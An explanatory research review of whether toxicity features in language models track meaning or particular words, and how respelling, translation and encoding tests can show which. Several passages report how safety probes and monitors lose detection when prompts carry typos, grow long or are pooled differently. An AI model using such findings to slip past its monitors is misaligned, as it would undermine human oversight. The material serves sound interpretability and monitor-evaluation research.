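# Do toxicity features in language models survive misspelling, translation and encoding?

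## What is a toxicity feature, and when is it bound to words?

A toxicity feature is a part of a language model's internal state that is more active on toxic text than on clean text. Researchers look for such features so they can monitor a model for harmful use and make its output less offensive by turning the features down. Both uses assume that a feature responds to toxicity itself, but it may respond only to a few dozen rude words. On most text, nobody would notice the difference.

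### Tokens, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens. A token is often a whole common word, such as "garbage", or a fragment of a rare or misspelled one. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 24 layers, and each activation holds 1,024 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best are the most likely to come next.

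A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding out what an activation contains. It is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. After training on comments that people have labelled, a probe might return 0.97 for an insult and 0.02 for a remark about the weather. The weights form a vector, so a probe also picks out a direction in the space of activations.

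Each layer also contains a feed-forward block (or MLP) with thousands of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a key and a value. The key determines how strongly the neuron fires on the current activation, and the value is the vector the neuron then adds to that activation. In one example, a key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value raises the probability of "while".

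A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. It learns these directions, called SAE features, without labels. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show one in Google's Gemma-2 that fires on the word "primary". *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines a feature as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. For a toxicity feature, it is hard to know whether that concept is the swear word or the insult.

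### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

The best-known search for toxicity inside a model comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a model less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To study its effect, the researchers first had to find where toxicity was represented in GPT-2 medium.

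Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on the Jigsaw toxic comment collection, which contains 561,808 comments from Wikipedia. *ConvAbuse* (2021) lists the original labels as toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate, but Lee and colleagues used only toxic and non-toxic. They averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens of a comment and trained the probe on 90% of the comments. It classified 94% of the rest correctly. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined a version of the Jigsaw data in which 9.6% of the comments were abusive. If the larger collection has a similar make-up, a classifier that called every comment clean would score about 90%, only slightly below the probe's score.

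Next they went from the probe to the model's own weights. With 4,096 neurons in each of 24 layers, GPT-2 medium has 98,304 value vectors. Lee and colleagues measured the angle between each of these and the probe's direction, and kept the 128 that pointed most nearly the same way. To see what these vectors do, they used the fact that a feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors:

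MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming activation, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, and σ is a fixed function that lets positive inputs through and pushes negative ones towards zero. When neuron i fires, it changes the score of a token w by mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ), where e_w is the stored vector for that token. Ranking the vocabulary by e_w · vᵢ therefore shows which tokens vᵢ promotes.

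Each list seemed to cover a different kind of toxicity. One vector in layer 19 promoted swear words together with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Lee and colleagues then subtracted vectors from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. The unaltered model's continuations averaged 0.453 on Perspective API, an automated tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Subtracting the layer 19 vector lowered the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. This is good evidence that these directions affect the model's output, but it is also roughly what one would expect from the token lists, since subtracting a direction that raises the scores of swear words makes swear words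 less likely.

Later work found these neurons somewhat less important than they first appeared. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the method in four models, selecting the 256 neurons in each whose value vectors were nearest the probe. Changes in those neurons' activity accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect on the toxicity of generated text. The token lists were also less consistently toxic outside GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's top tokens included swear words, but also "en" and "kommen".

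### Naming a feature by the words it promotes

The ranking e_w · vᵢ can be computed from the model's weights alone, without any input text. Whether the neuron fires depends on the key kᵢ, which the ranking leaves out. A neuron whose top-ranked words are swear words might fire on swear words, on angry prose in general, or on phrases that a swear word usually completes. One of Lee and colleagues' prompts, "You are such a piece of", contains no profanity, but GPT-2 readily completes it with some. Any neuron that helps produce that completion must fire before the swear word appears.

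Lee and colleagues measured how strongly their toxic neurons fired while the model was generating text from provocative prompts. This measurement cannot separate a neuron that responds to an insult already in the text from one that fires because the model is about to produce one.

The words a neuron promotes can differ greatly from the text it detects. Geva and colleagues took the passage that most strongly activated each key and checked whether the next token in the passage was also the value's top token. In the first ten of the model's sixteen layers, the two almost never matched. Agreement then rose to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still much too low to infer a neuron's trigger from the words it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about business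 and finance but promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A reader who saw only the promoted words would classify it as a feature for violence.

Arad and colleagues measured both roles for 100 random SAE features in each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Their input score is the share of a feature's strongest trigger tokens that are also among the tokens its direction points to. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour those same tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. They behaved mostly as detectors in the first half of the layers and mostly as promoters in the last third. Amplifying one feature in layer 22 made the model write about hair, but none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among the hair words its direction points to. The label "profanity" on a late-layer toxicity feature may therefore describe only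 what the feature makes the model write.

### Two hypotheses about what a feature detects

Suppose researchers set aside how a feature affects the model's output and know that it fires when the model reads toxic comments. The feature could be word-bound, meaning that it depends on particular words or spellings and stops firing when someone writes the same meaning differently. Or it could be abstract, meaning that it responds to the insult or threat however it is written. Consider three sentences: "You are an idiot", "You have the brains of a houseplant", and "The word 'idiot' comes from Greek". A word-bound feature would fire on the first and third, and an abstract one on the first and second.

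Some features are word-bound in the strictest sense. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for SAE features whose activity comes almost entirely from one vocabulary item and its variants, such as capitalised or inflected forms. They found 364 in GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer. That count equals 1.48% of the number of features in one layer, compared with 0.14% in the much larger Gemma-2-9B. These features are rare, but a toxicity feature could be word-bound without being one of them, for example if it responded to forty different slurs.

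It is hard to tell the two accounts apart using ordinary test sets, because most of the toxic text in them is openly rude. Wiegand and colleagues measured the share of abusive comments in several datasets that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive terms. In the Jigsaw data the share was 76.9%, which they treat as a lower bound because the lexicon is incomplete. A feature that only detected words in this lexicon would therefore catch over three quarters of the abusive comments. The same bias appears in model-generated text. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) found that outputs with a toxicity score of 0.8 or more scored high on profanity and insult, and lower on threats and attacks on identity.

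Testing only on abuse without abusive words helps, but a classifier can still rely on other words that are common in the abusive examples it was trained on. One Twitter dataset in the study by Wiegand and colleagues contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. A classifier trained on it labelled 70% of a fresh sample of tweets about football or sport as abusive, although at most about 5% were.

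For SAE features there is a further, theoretical reason for suspicion. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that supposedly track reasoning, but their argument carries over. They model an activation as

h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait" in reasoning text, and g is random variation spread over k − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways of phrasing the same thing. An SAE pays a penalty, of strength λ, for every direction it uses. The cue sits in one direction and is worth the price. The rest arrives in slivers of typical size b/√(k − 1), and the penalty sets to zero any sliver smaller than λ/2. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy the SAE recovers from the spread-out part is at most

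b²√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Put swear words in the place of "wait", and the endless other ways to insult someone in the place of g, and the prediction is that an SAE will tend to keep the swear words.

The model is deliberately simplified, and the variation it describes as lost is missing only from the SAE's summary. The activation itself still contains that variation, and a different detector might find it. The experiments are nevertheless consistent with the model. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the candidate "reasoning features". Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for toxicity, where the cues and the models' training data are different.

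Both accounts may also be partly right. When Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to describe what activated 160 keys, the students mostly found shallow patterns in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The passages that activated one key in layer 6 were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases". A toxicity feature of that kind would activate only on a certain word in a hostile setting. It would not activate on the remark about Greek, and it would also miss the houseplant example.

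### Toxic language, harmful requests and refusal

"Harm" covers at least three targets in this literature, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others. Toxic language is abusive or offensive, and includes insults, threats, slurs and obscenity. A harmful request is defined by what is requested, and can be polite. Refusal is a way the model responds, and a model may refuse a harmless question or answer a dangerous one. GPT-2 has toxic vectors even though it was never trained to refuse.

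Harmful content often contains no toxic language. *LifeTox* (2023), which introduces a dataset of ethical and unethical life advice, reports how often profanity occurs in the unsafe examples of several datasets. The rate is 1.3% in HarmfulQ, which tests answers to harmful questions, for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and 18.5% in BeaverTails, a larger safety dataset. One piece of advice in LifeTox is to stand a fragile antique by the door so that an intrusive landlord will break it and owe the tenant a month's rent. The scheme is dishonest, but describing it requires no profanity. Perspective API, which is built to detect toxic language, performs very poorly on such material. Its F1 score for unsafe text, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale to 100, was 9.1 on LifeTox and 7.5 on BeaverTails.

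In any test that rewrites text, a toxicity feature may fail on a misspelled slur because it responded only to the usual spelling. A feature for harmful requests can rely less on profanity, but it could still depend on other telltale words, such as the names of weapons or drugs.

### How researchers pick toxicity features now

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, show how current SAE work labels a feature as a toxicity feature. They target toxic language in text generated by GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. To find features, they gave the models a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms. They picked out the five SAE features with the strongest activity and the ten that fired on the most tokens, then read automatic descriptions of each and discarded the irrelevant ones. This left three to eight features per layer for each method.

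Steering, which here means subtracting a feature's direction during generation, reduces swearing. At the highest strengths, it brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, but almost everything the model wrote was incoherent. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 with little loss of fluency.

The procedure gives weak evidence of what the features detect, because a search that begins with a list of swear words will favour features that respond to swear words. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only English and focused on profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks, and that their method may overlook features for toxicity that depends on context.

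In a more telling side experiment, Goyal and colleagues asked a chat version of Gemma about the history of swear words and why slurs do harm, and steered it only at tokens where a toxicity feature fired. The answers stayed sensible, but some of the offensive words came out censored or garbled, which they regard as the ideal outcome. The features were therefore firing at or just before those words, even in explanations that insulted nobody. A word-bound feature would behave this way, although the evidence is a few answers that they inspected by hand.

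## How can respelling, translating or encoding a text show what a feature tracks?

Researchers can test whether a toxicity feature depends on particular words by changing the words and keeping the meaning. They collect texts on which the feature fires and apply a surface transformation to each, changing its spelling, language, alphabet or code in a way that should preserve the meaning. They then run the model on the new versions and count how often the feature still fires. A feature that tracks meaning should mostly keep firing, while one tied to particular words should mostly stop. But a feature can also stop because the model could not understand the rewritten text, or keep firing because it responds to odd spelling.

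### Tests of text filters

The idea comes from work on automatic hate speech detectors. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) found that seven detectors were brittle when the surface of a text changed, and that character-based detectors held up better than word-based ones. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) found that respelling lowered Perspective API's scores, and that correcting the spelling before scoring brought most of them back up.

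*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) named this kind of test an invariance test and gave it a general form. The tester makes a change that should not affect the correct label and expects the prediction to stay the same. The idea came from a software engineering technique in which programmers who don't know a program's correct output check that its outputs for related inputs are consistent.

A filter that flags everything would pass an invariance test, because its answer never changes. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of 29 tests for English filters, includes both misspelled hateful statements and harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones. One filter recognised 89% of hateful statements containing a certain kind of misspelling, but it wrongly flagged 96% of harmless sentences such as one saying that nobody in some group deserves to die. Another filter correctly left 96% of those harmless sentences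 unflagged but recognised only 11% of the misspelled hateful statements.

Ma and colleagues applied the same two requirements in their study of reasoning features. A feature had to keep firing when the reasoning was paraphrased and stay off when a text merely contained phrases typical of reasoning. No candidate met both. Their test was severe, though, because they had a language model write paraphrases specifically to turn each feature off. A feature that failed it might still survive most ordinary rewording.

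The choice of starting texts also matters, because respelling swear words can test a feature only on posts that contain them. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) found that the share of abusive posts with at least one slur or swear word ranged from 26% to 98% across three social media datasets.

### What each transformation changes

Respelling, which includes misspelling and leetspeak (informal spelling that replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols), keeps a text's language, grammar and word order. It mainly changes the tokens, so a feature that responds to one particular token may no longer activate.

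Translation replaces nearly all the words and some of the grammar, and it may change the alphabet. If a feature stops firing after translation from English into Russian, the cause could be the words, the language or the letters. Changing only the alphabet tests the effect of the letters separately, because the language and the words stay the same. Encoding changes all the visible text, so the model has to work out the code before it can represent what the original words mean.

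These changes also alter a text's length in tokens. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, counted the tokens that Google's Gemma 3 uses for sentences from news, travel and educational texts. English took 1.2 tokens per word and Russian 1.9, while Serbian took 2.0 in Latin letters and 2.3 in Cyrillic. A comment translated from English can therefore take nearly twice as many tokens as the original, even with about the same number of words.

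Some meanings cannot be translated directly. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the earlier tests to ten other languages, had to leave out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a second, harmless meaning because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. If a translator picks a milder insult, the text becomes less toxic, and a weaker response from the feature would be correct.

### Four measures and what they hide

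The miss rate is the most direct result. Of the texts on which a feature should fire, it is the share on which the feature does not:

miss rate = texts on which the feature fails to fire / texts on which it should fire

The miss rate doesn't count false alarms, so a feature that fires on every text has a miss rate of 0%. It also counts a miss the same way whether the feature's activity fell slightly or collapsed completely. Karne counted an SAE feature as firing if its activity exceeded a threshold learned in training. In one layer, 11.6% of the active features were within 10% of that threshold, where a small drop is enough to produce a miss.

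Jaccard overlap compares all the features active on two versions of a text by dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. In the layer just mentioned, about 22 features were active on a typical text. Two texts with 22 active features each that share 12 have 32 distinct features between them, so their overlap is 12/32, or 0.38. If they shared only five, the overlap would be 5/39, or 0.13, which is also the average that Karne found for unrelated English and Russian sentences. The measure doesn't show which features were lost, so the overlap could be high even if the toxicity feature was among the few that stopped firing.

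AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. It is also the average true-positive rate over all possible false-positive rates, as *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* points out. That average includes settings at which a monitor would flag half of all harmless messages, too many for practical use.

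A small drop in AUROC can hide a large drop in detection. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe to detect malicious intent in prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, then added about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A high AUROC can also hide poor detection when the text is unchanged. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives.

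The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is closer to what an operator of a monitor would experience, but very few texts determine the threshold. In a test with 500 harmless texts, it depends on the five with the highest scores. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and repeated the tests with different draws of reference examples. For one model, detection of one family of jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 100% between draws, although overall AUROC was fairly stable. True-positive rates at low false-positive rates therefore need to be measured over repeated runs.

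### Controls

A miss rate of 30% on respelled insults is hard to interpret without a comparison. Paraphrases in the same language provide one, because any rewording will turn off some features. Researchers also chose starting texts on which the feature fired, which raises the miss rate because borderline cases can only change from hits to misses. Karne's features, which responded to ordinary topics such as diseases and political leaders, missed between 7% and 15% of English paraphrases, depending on the layer. When the spelling or language changes, only misses beyond that level are evidence against the feature. Native speakers checked the paraphrases for meaning and fluency, accepting 96% of the English ones unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest.

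Harmless texts need the same transformation as the harmful ones. If a feature fires on 70% of respelled insults and 65% of respelled weather reports, it is mostly detecting the respelling. Leaving the harmless texts plain would also make the AUROC misleading, because a detector could score well by detecting the respelling instead of the harm.

A third comparison uses unrelated texts in the same form. Karne paired each sentence with another on a different subject, in the same language and alphabet and within three words of the same length. The features did not fire on 77% to 96% of these unrelated sentences, so language and alphabet alone could not explain why the features kept firing on translations.

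A simple word counter is a useful addition to a respelling test. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a described case breaks a written rule. On four of seven public benchmarks, a model that only counted words, without seeing the rule, did so well that the benchmark could not show whether a detector had used the rule. If a word counter still worked on respelled texts, that would show that they contain telltale words the respelling left unchanged.

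The text must also contain what the feature is supposed to detect. When Karne inspected 60 misses by hand, the concept in the feature's label was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other cases, the label described the feature poorly and the concept it named was absent, so the feature had not missed it. Human toxicity ratings of the original comments reduce this problem, although they cannot show which part of a comment activated the feature.

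Finally, researchers need to check that the model understood the transformed text. David and colleagues had a Claude model compare answers to clean and misspelled prompts. In 94.6% of 594 pairs, it judged that the tested model had taken both versions to ask for the same thing, which supports their claim that typing errors seldom changed the apparent intent. But this figure is an average over three models, light and heavy misspelling, and harmful and harmless prompts. To support a claim about a feature, researchers need the rate among the texts on which the feature failed.

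### Understood or not, firing or not

Combining the comprehension check with the feature's response gives four possible outcomes for each transformed text.

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Model understands the text | The feature survived this change. It may be abstract, or it may respond to something that the change left in place. | The feature depends on the original form, which is evidence that it is word-bound. |
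| Model does not understand the text | The feature responds to a surviving fragment or to the unusual form itself. | Nothing follows, because the model may have had no representation of the meaning for the feature to detect. |

If a feature fires on an insult but not on a respelled, translated or encoded version, that suggests the feature tracks specific words, but only if the model understands the altered version. A feature that fires on both an English insult and its French translation could track their shared meaning, but it could also respond to a list of swear words from both languages.

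An invented example shows how much the comprehension check can matter. Suppose a feature fires on 900 plain toxic comments. When researchers respell all of them, the feature fires on 540, a miss rate of 40%. They also ask the model to restate each respelled comment in plain English, and it succeeds with 700.

| Invented example | Fires | Does not fire | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can restate the comment | 525 | 175 | 700 | 25% |
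| Model cannot restate it | 15 | 185 | 200 | 92.5% |
| All comments | 540 | 360 | 900 | 40% |

In 185 of the 360 misses, the model also failed to understand the text. The miss rate that is relevant to the feature is 25%. If ordinary paraphrases of the same comments produced a miss rate of 10%, the respelling would account for about 15 percentage points.

The 25% may be too low for heavy respelling, because the comments that the model can restate are probably the more lightly respelled ones. Restating a comment is also an imperfect test of whether the model understood it on reading. A model asked to decode a sentence may work out the meaning as it writes, even if that meaning was absent from its activations when it first read the text. The feature would then look tied to particular words, even though there was no meaning in the activations for it to respond to. Comprehension failure is likely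 to matter most for encoded text.

### Reading one token, the average or the maximum

A feature has a separate value at every token, but the test needs one verdict for the whole text. If the values are s₁ to sₙ, the three simplest choices are:

last token: sₙ

mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

maximum: the largest of s₁, …, sₙ

The model computes the last token's activation from everything before it, so that activation can act as a summary of the text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that averaging activations across tokens dilutes a signal present in only a few of them, while taking the maximum preserves the signal but is more sensitive to outliers. In that paper, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

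The choice between the maximum and the mean can decide whether a feature passes. In another invented example, an insulting comment has 20 tokens, one of which is a slur. The feature's value is 10 on the slur and 0 everywhere else, so the maximum is 10 and the mean is 0.5. Respelling splits the slur into four fragments, each with a value of 2, and the comment now has 23 tokens. The maximum falls to 2, so the feature would miss the comment at a threshold of 5. The mean falls to 8/23, or about 0.35, which is still above a threshold of 0.3.

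David and colleagues measured how much real detectors depend on this choice. They compared a few typos, mostly near the end of a prompt, with typos in every second word. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| How the probe reads the prompt | A few errors, mostly near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
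| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Learned weighted average of all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

For the same model and prompts, a few errors near the end appear to do more damage than errors throughout if you read only the last token, but less if you average over all tokens. The three probes that used all tokens also passed each activation through a small neural network first. That does not explain the difference in the first column, because the last-token probe still lost 12.5 points when David and colleagues gave it a similar network.

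Length makes the problem worse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When such requests appeared inside very long prompts full of computer code, a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them. One probe based on maxima missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Respelling and translation lengthen texts far less, but the added length affects a mean or a maximum in the same way.

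Taking the maximum over all tokens can make the test useless for SAE features. Karne found that it pushed the overlap between feature sets close to 1.0, which left no clear gap between matching and unrelated texts. Of the three choices, only the last token separated them cleanly. Ma and colleagues chose the maximum because it depends less on a text's length and on repeated cues, but a single inserted token can then be enough to turn a feature on.

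A detector can lose accuracy just because researchers apply it at different tokens from the ones they trained it on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and scored them by their maximum over all tokens. AUROC fell in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for a direction that tracked truthfulness, even though the texts were unchanged. A fair test therefore scores the plain and transformed versions the same way and reports how well the detector works on the plain ones.

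## How does a language model read a misspelled word?

A toxicity feature can respond to the meaning of a misspelled insult only if the model has recovered the intended word. Researchers have traced how models do this, mostly with harmless words. A misspelled word usually enters the model as several fragments, and over the following layers the model often rebuilds a representation of the whole word at the position of the last fragment. Whether a misspelling keeps a feature from responding may therefore depend on which layer the feature is in.

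### From fragments to a word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "development", which is a single token with its own stored vector. The misspelling "develoment" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "de", "vel" and "oment". Each fragment has its own vector, and none of the three means "development".

At this point the fragments are not yet linked to the original word. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words and compared the activation at the last fragment with that for the intact word. At the bottom of the Llama models they tested, the two activations were unrelated, even for light scrambling. Their similarity rose with depth and, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, ended close to 1 for lightly scrambled words and at about 0.5 when all the inner letters had moved.

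These models rebuild the word at its last fragment, "oment", because they process text from left to right. The activation at "de" cannot contain anything about the letters that follow. Attention, the part of each layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, brings the pieces together. Kaplan and colleagues found that in layers 1 and 2 of Meta's Llama2-7B, the second token of a two-token word drew on the token before it much more than a one-token word did. From layer 3 on, it mostly drew on that token less than a one-token word did, and by then the feed-forward blocks had begun to supply the word itself.

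### The inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues call the words that a model can recognise in this way its inner lexicon. To measure it, they took single-token words from Wikipedia articles, split each at random into two to five fragments, and supplied the 100 preceding tokens as context. At every layer, they compared the last fragment's activation with the stored input vectors of the whole vocabulary. If the closest vector belonged to the original word, they counted the word as retrieved.

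In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, retrieval peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. It then declined, possibly because the model had moved on to predicting the next word. The model retrieved 93.2% of the split words in at least one layer.

Misspelled words were harder to recover. The researchers swapped two letters, deleted one or inserted one, which also broke the words into fragments. Retrieval again peaked around layer 15, but at only about 40%, and 34% of the words did not appear in any layer. The model can therefore usually reassemble a word that has only been split, but changed letters are a bigger obstacle because the fragments no longer spell the word.

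Many words are split into several tokens even when they are spelled correctly. Kaplan and colleagues took the activation at the last token of such words and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model succeeded 64% of the time with activations from layers 5 to 7, but it could not repeat 22.6% of the words with activations from any layer. In a related test, the real words that their classifier mistook for gibberish were often rare. An obscure slur might also be missing from the model's inner lexicon, and then the model would have no entry to retrieve when someone misspelled it.

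The feed-forward blocks seem to supply much of the rebuilt word. Their outputs matched the original word a few layers before the activation as a whole did. To test whether these outputs mattered, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then deleted only the feed-forward outputs that matched the full word, which came from about 5% of the layers. Retrieval fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect. The model also used the rebuilt words. When the researchers split country names in two, it gave the right capital 88% of the time. Random deletions lowered this to 74%, and targeted ones to 41%.

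Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They fed models correctly spelled questions one character at a time and checked how many of the original tokens they could read from the activations. The table shows the results for a set of easy science questions.

| Model | Words recovered at the best layer | Accuracy with normal tokens | Accuracy with single characters |
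|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

Qwen answered nearly as well as before even though barely half of the words were recoverable, so a model can understand words that this kind of measurement misses. The rebuilt words still mattered, because accuracy dropped substantially in all three models when Yang and colleagues removed those words' directions from the activations, starting in the early layers.

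Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter there and most of the rest in its middle to late layers. Removing the words that Llama recovered late made little difference to its answers, which suggests that it had already used the relevant information by then.

### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the individual components involved in handling typos. They asked models to name the word that a dictionary definition describes, using only definitions that each model could already answer. Then they inserted a random letter or digit into an important word in the definition. For example, "a young swan", whose answer is "cygnet", might become "a youneg swan".

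A typo changes the letters and also splits the token, so they needed a control for the splitting. They made a third version in which "young" kept its correct spelling but had the same number of fragments as "youneg". Each neuron n then received a score:

Δₙ = sₙ(typo) − max(sₙ(clean), sₙ(split))

Here sₙ is the neuron's average activity at the altered word and the answer. A high score means the neuron responds more to the wrong letters than to the clean word or the fragmentation. Tsuji and colleagues called the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons".

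The Gemma 2 models had many typo neurons in the first fifth of their layers, the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the last fifth, and all of them had many in between. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that early and late layers repair typos using nearby fragments, while middle layers use the wider context. They base this division largely on earlier accounts of what each stage of a model does.

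One of their comparisons supports a role for the middle layers. When Gemma models answered correctly despite a typo, more of the typo neurons lay between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. When the two larger models failed, more lay in the early layers. There is less support for a role for context. Wei and colleagues blanked out the words around a scrambled word and found almost no effect on how well the model rebuilt it. However, they tested only words of at least ten letters, and shorter words may depend more on context.

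Switching off the typo neurons in Gemma-2-2B lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. Accuracy on clean definitions fell further, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do much more than repair typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a neuron that helps fix a typo from one that the typo disrupts.

The evidence for specialised attention heads is even weaker. Each layer has several heads, which copy information between tokens in different ways. The heads that changed most on typos spread their attention more widely over the text. In Gemma-2-27B, switching off the 1.5% of heads with the largest changes lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 95% to 67%, but switching off the same number at random lowered it to 33%. The heads that changed most mattered more than random ones only in the smallest Gemma model.

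### How much noise can models tolerate?

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested much heavier noise on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In one condition, they made four edits to each affected word: a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion. In another, they shuffled all the letters of a word at random. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

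| Model | Clean text | Four edits in 30% of words | Four edits in every word | Every word shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 |

The best model could solve nine in ten problems that most people would find unreadable. The four edits probably did more damage than shuffling because they remove some of a word's letters and add others, while shuffling keeps them all. Fragmentation again did little harm, as Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of the problems when the words were spelled correctly but split into one token per character.

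Ordinary misspelling and leetspeak are usually much milder than four edits per word. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that a 10% typo rate lowered the scores of small Gemma models by 9.9% and those of large ones by 3.7%.

A model may do some of the decoding as it writes. Qwen3-30B usually wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. When Zhuo and colleagues told it not to rewrite problems in which half the words were shuffled, it solved 56.6% of them, down from 60.5% without the instruction. Most of its ability therefore did not depend on writing a clean copy, although it could still reason in writing.

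### A prediction for toxicity features

These results suggest that a toxicity feature's depth should affect how it responds to respelling. As a rough sketch, suppose the activation at the last fragment of a respelled word is

h = r·w + other information

where w is the direction that represents the whole word and r is how fully the model has rebuilt it. With the usual spelling, r is close to 1 from the start. After respelling, it begins near 0 and rises over the layers. A feature that depends on w should therefore fail if it reads an early layer. If it reads a later one, it should recover on the words that the model has rebuilt.

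This is a prediction about toxicity features based on experiments with ordinary words. For Llama2-7B, it implies that such a feature would miss nearly all misspelled words in the first few layers and about 60% around layer 15, where the retrieval rate was about 40%. The 60% figure may be too high, since results for Qwen2.5 show that a model can understand words that a retrieval test misses. Familiar respellings of swear words may also be easier to recognize than random typos, because they probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

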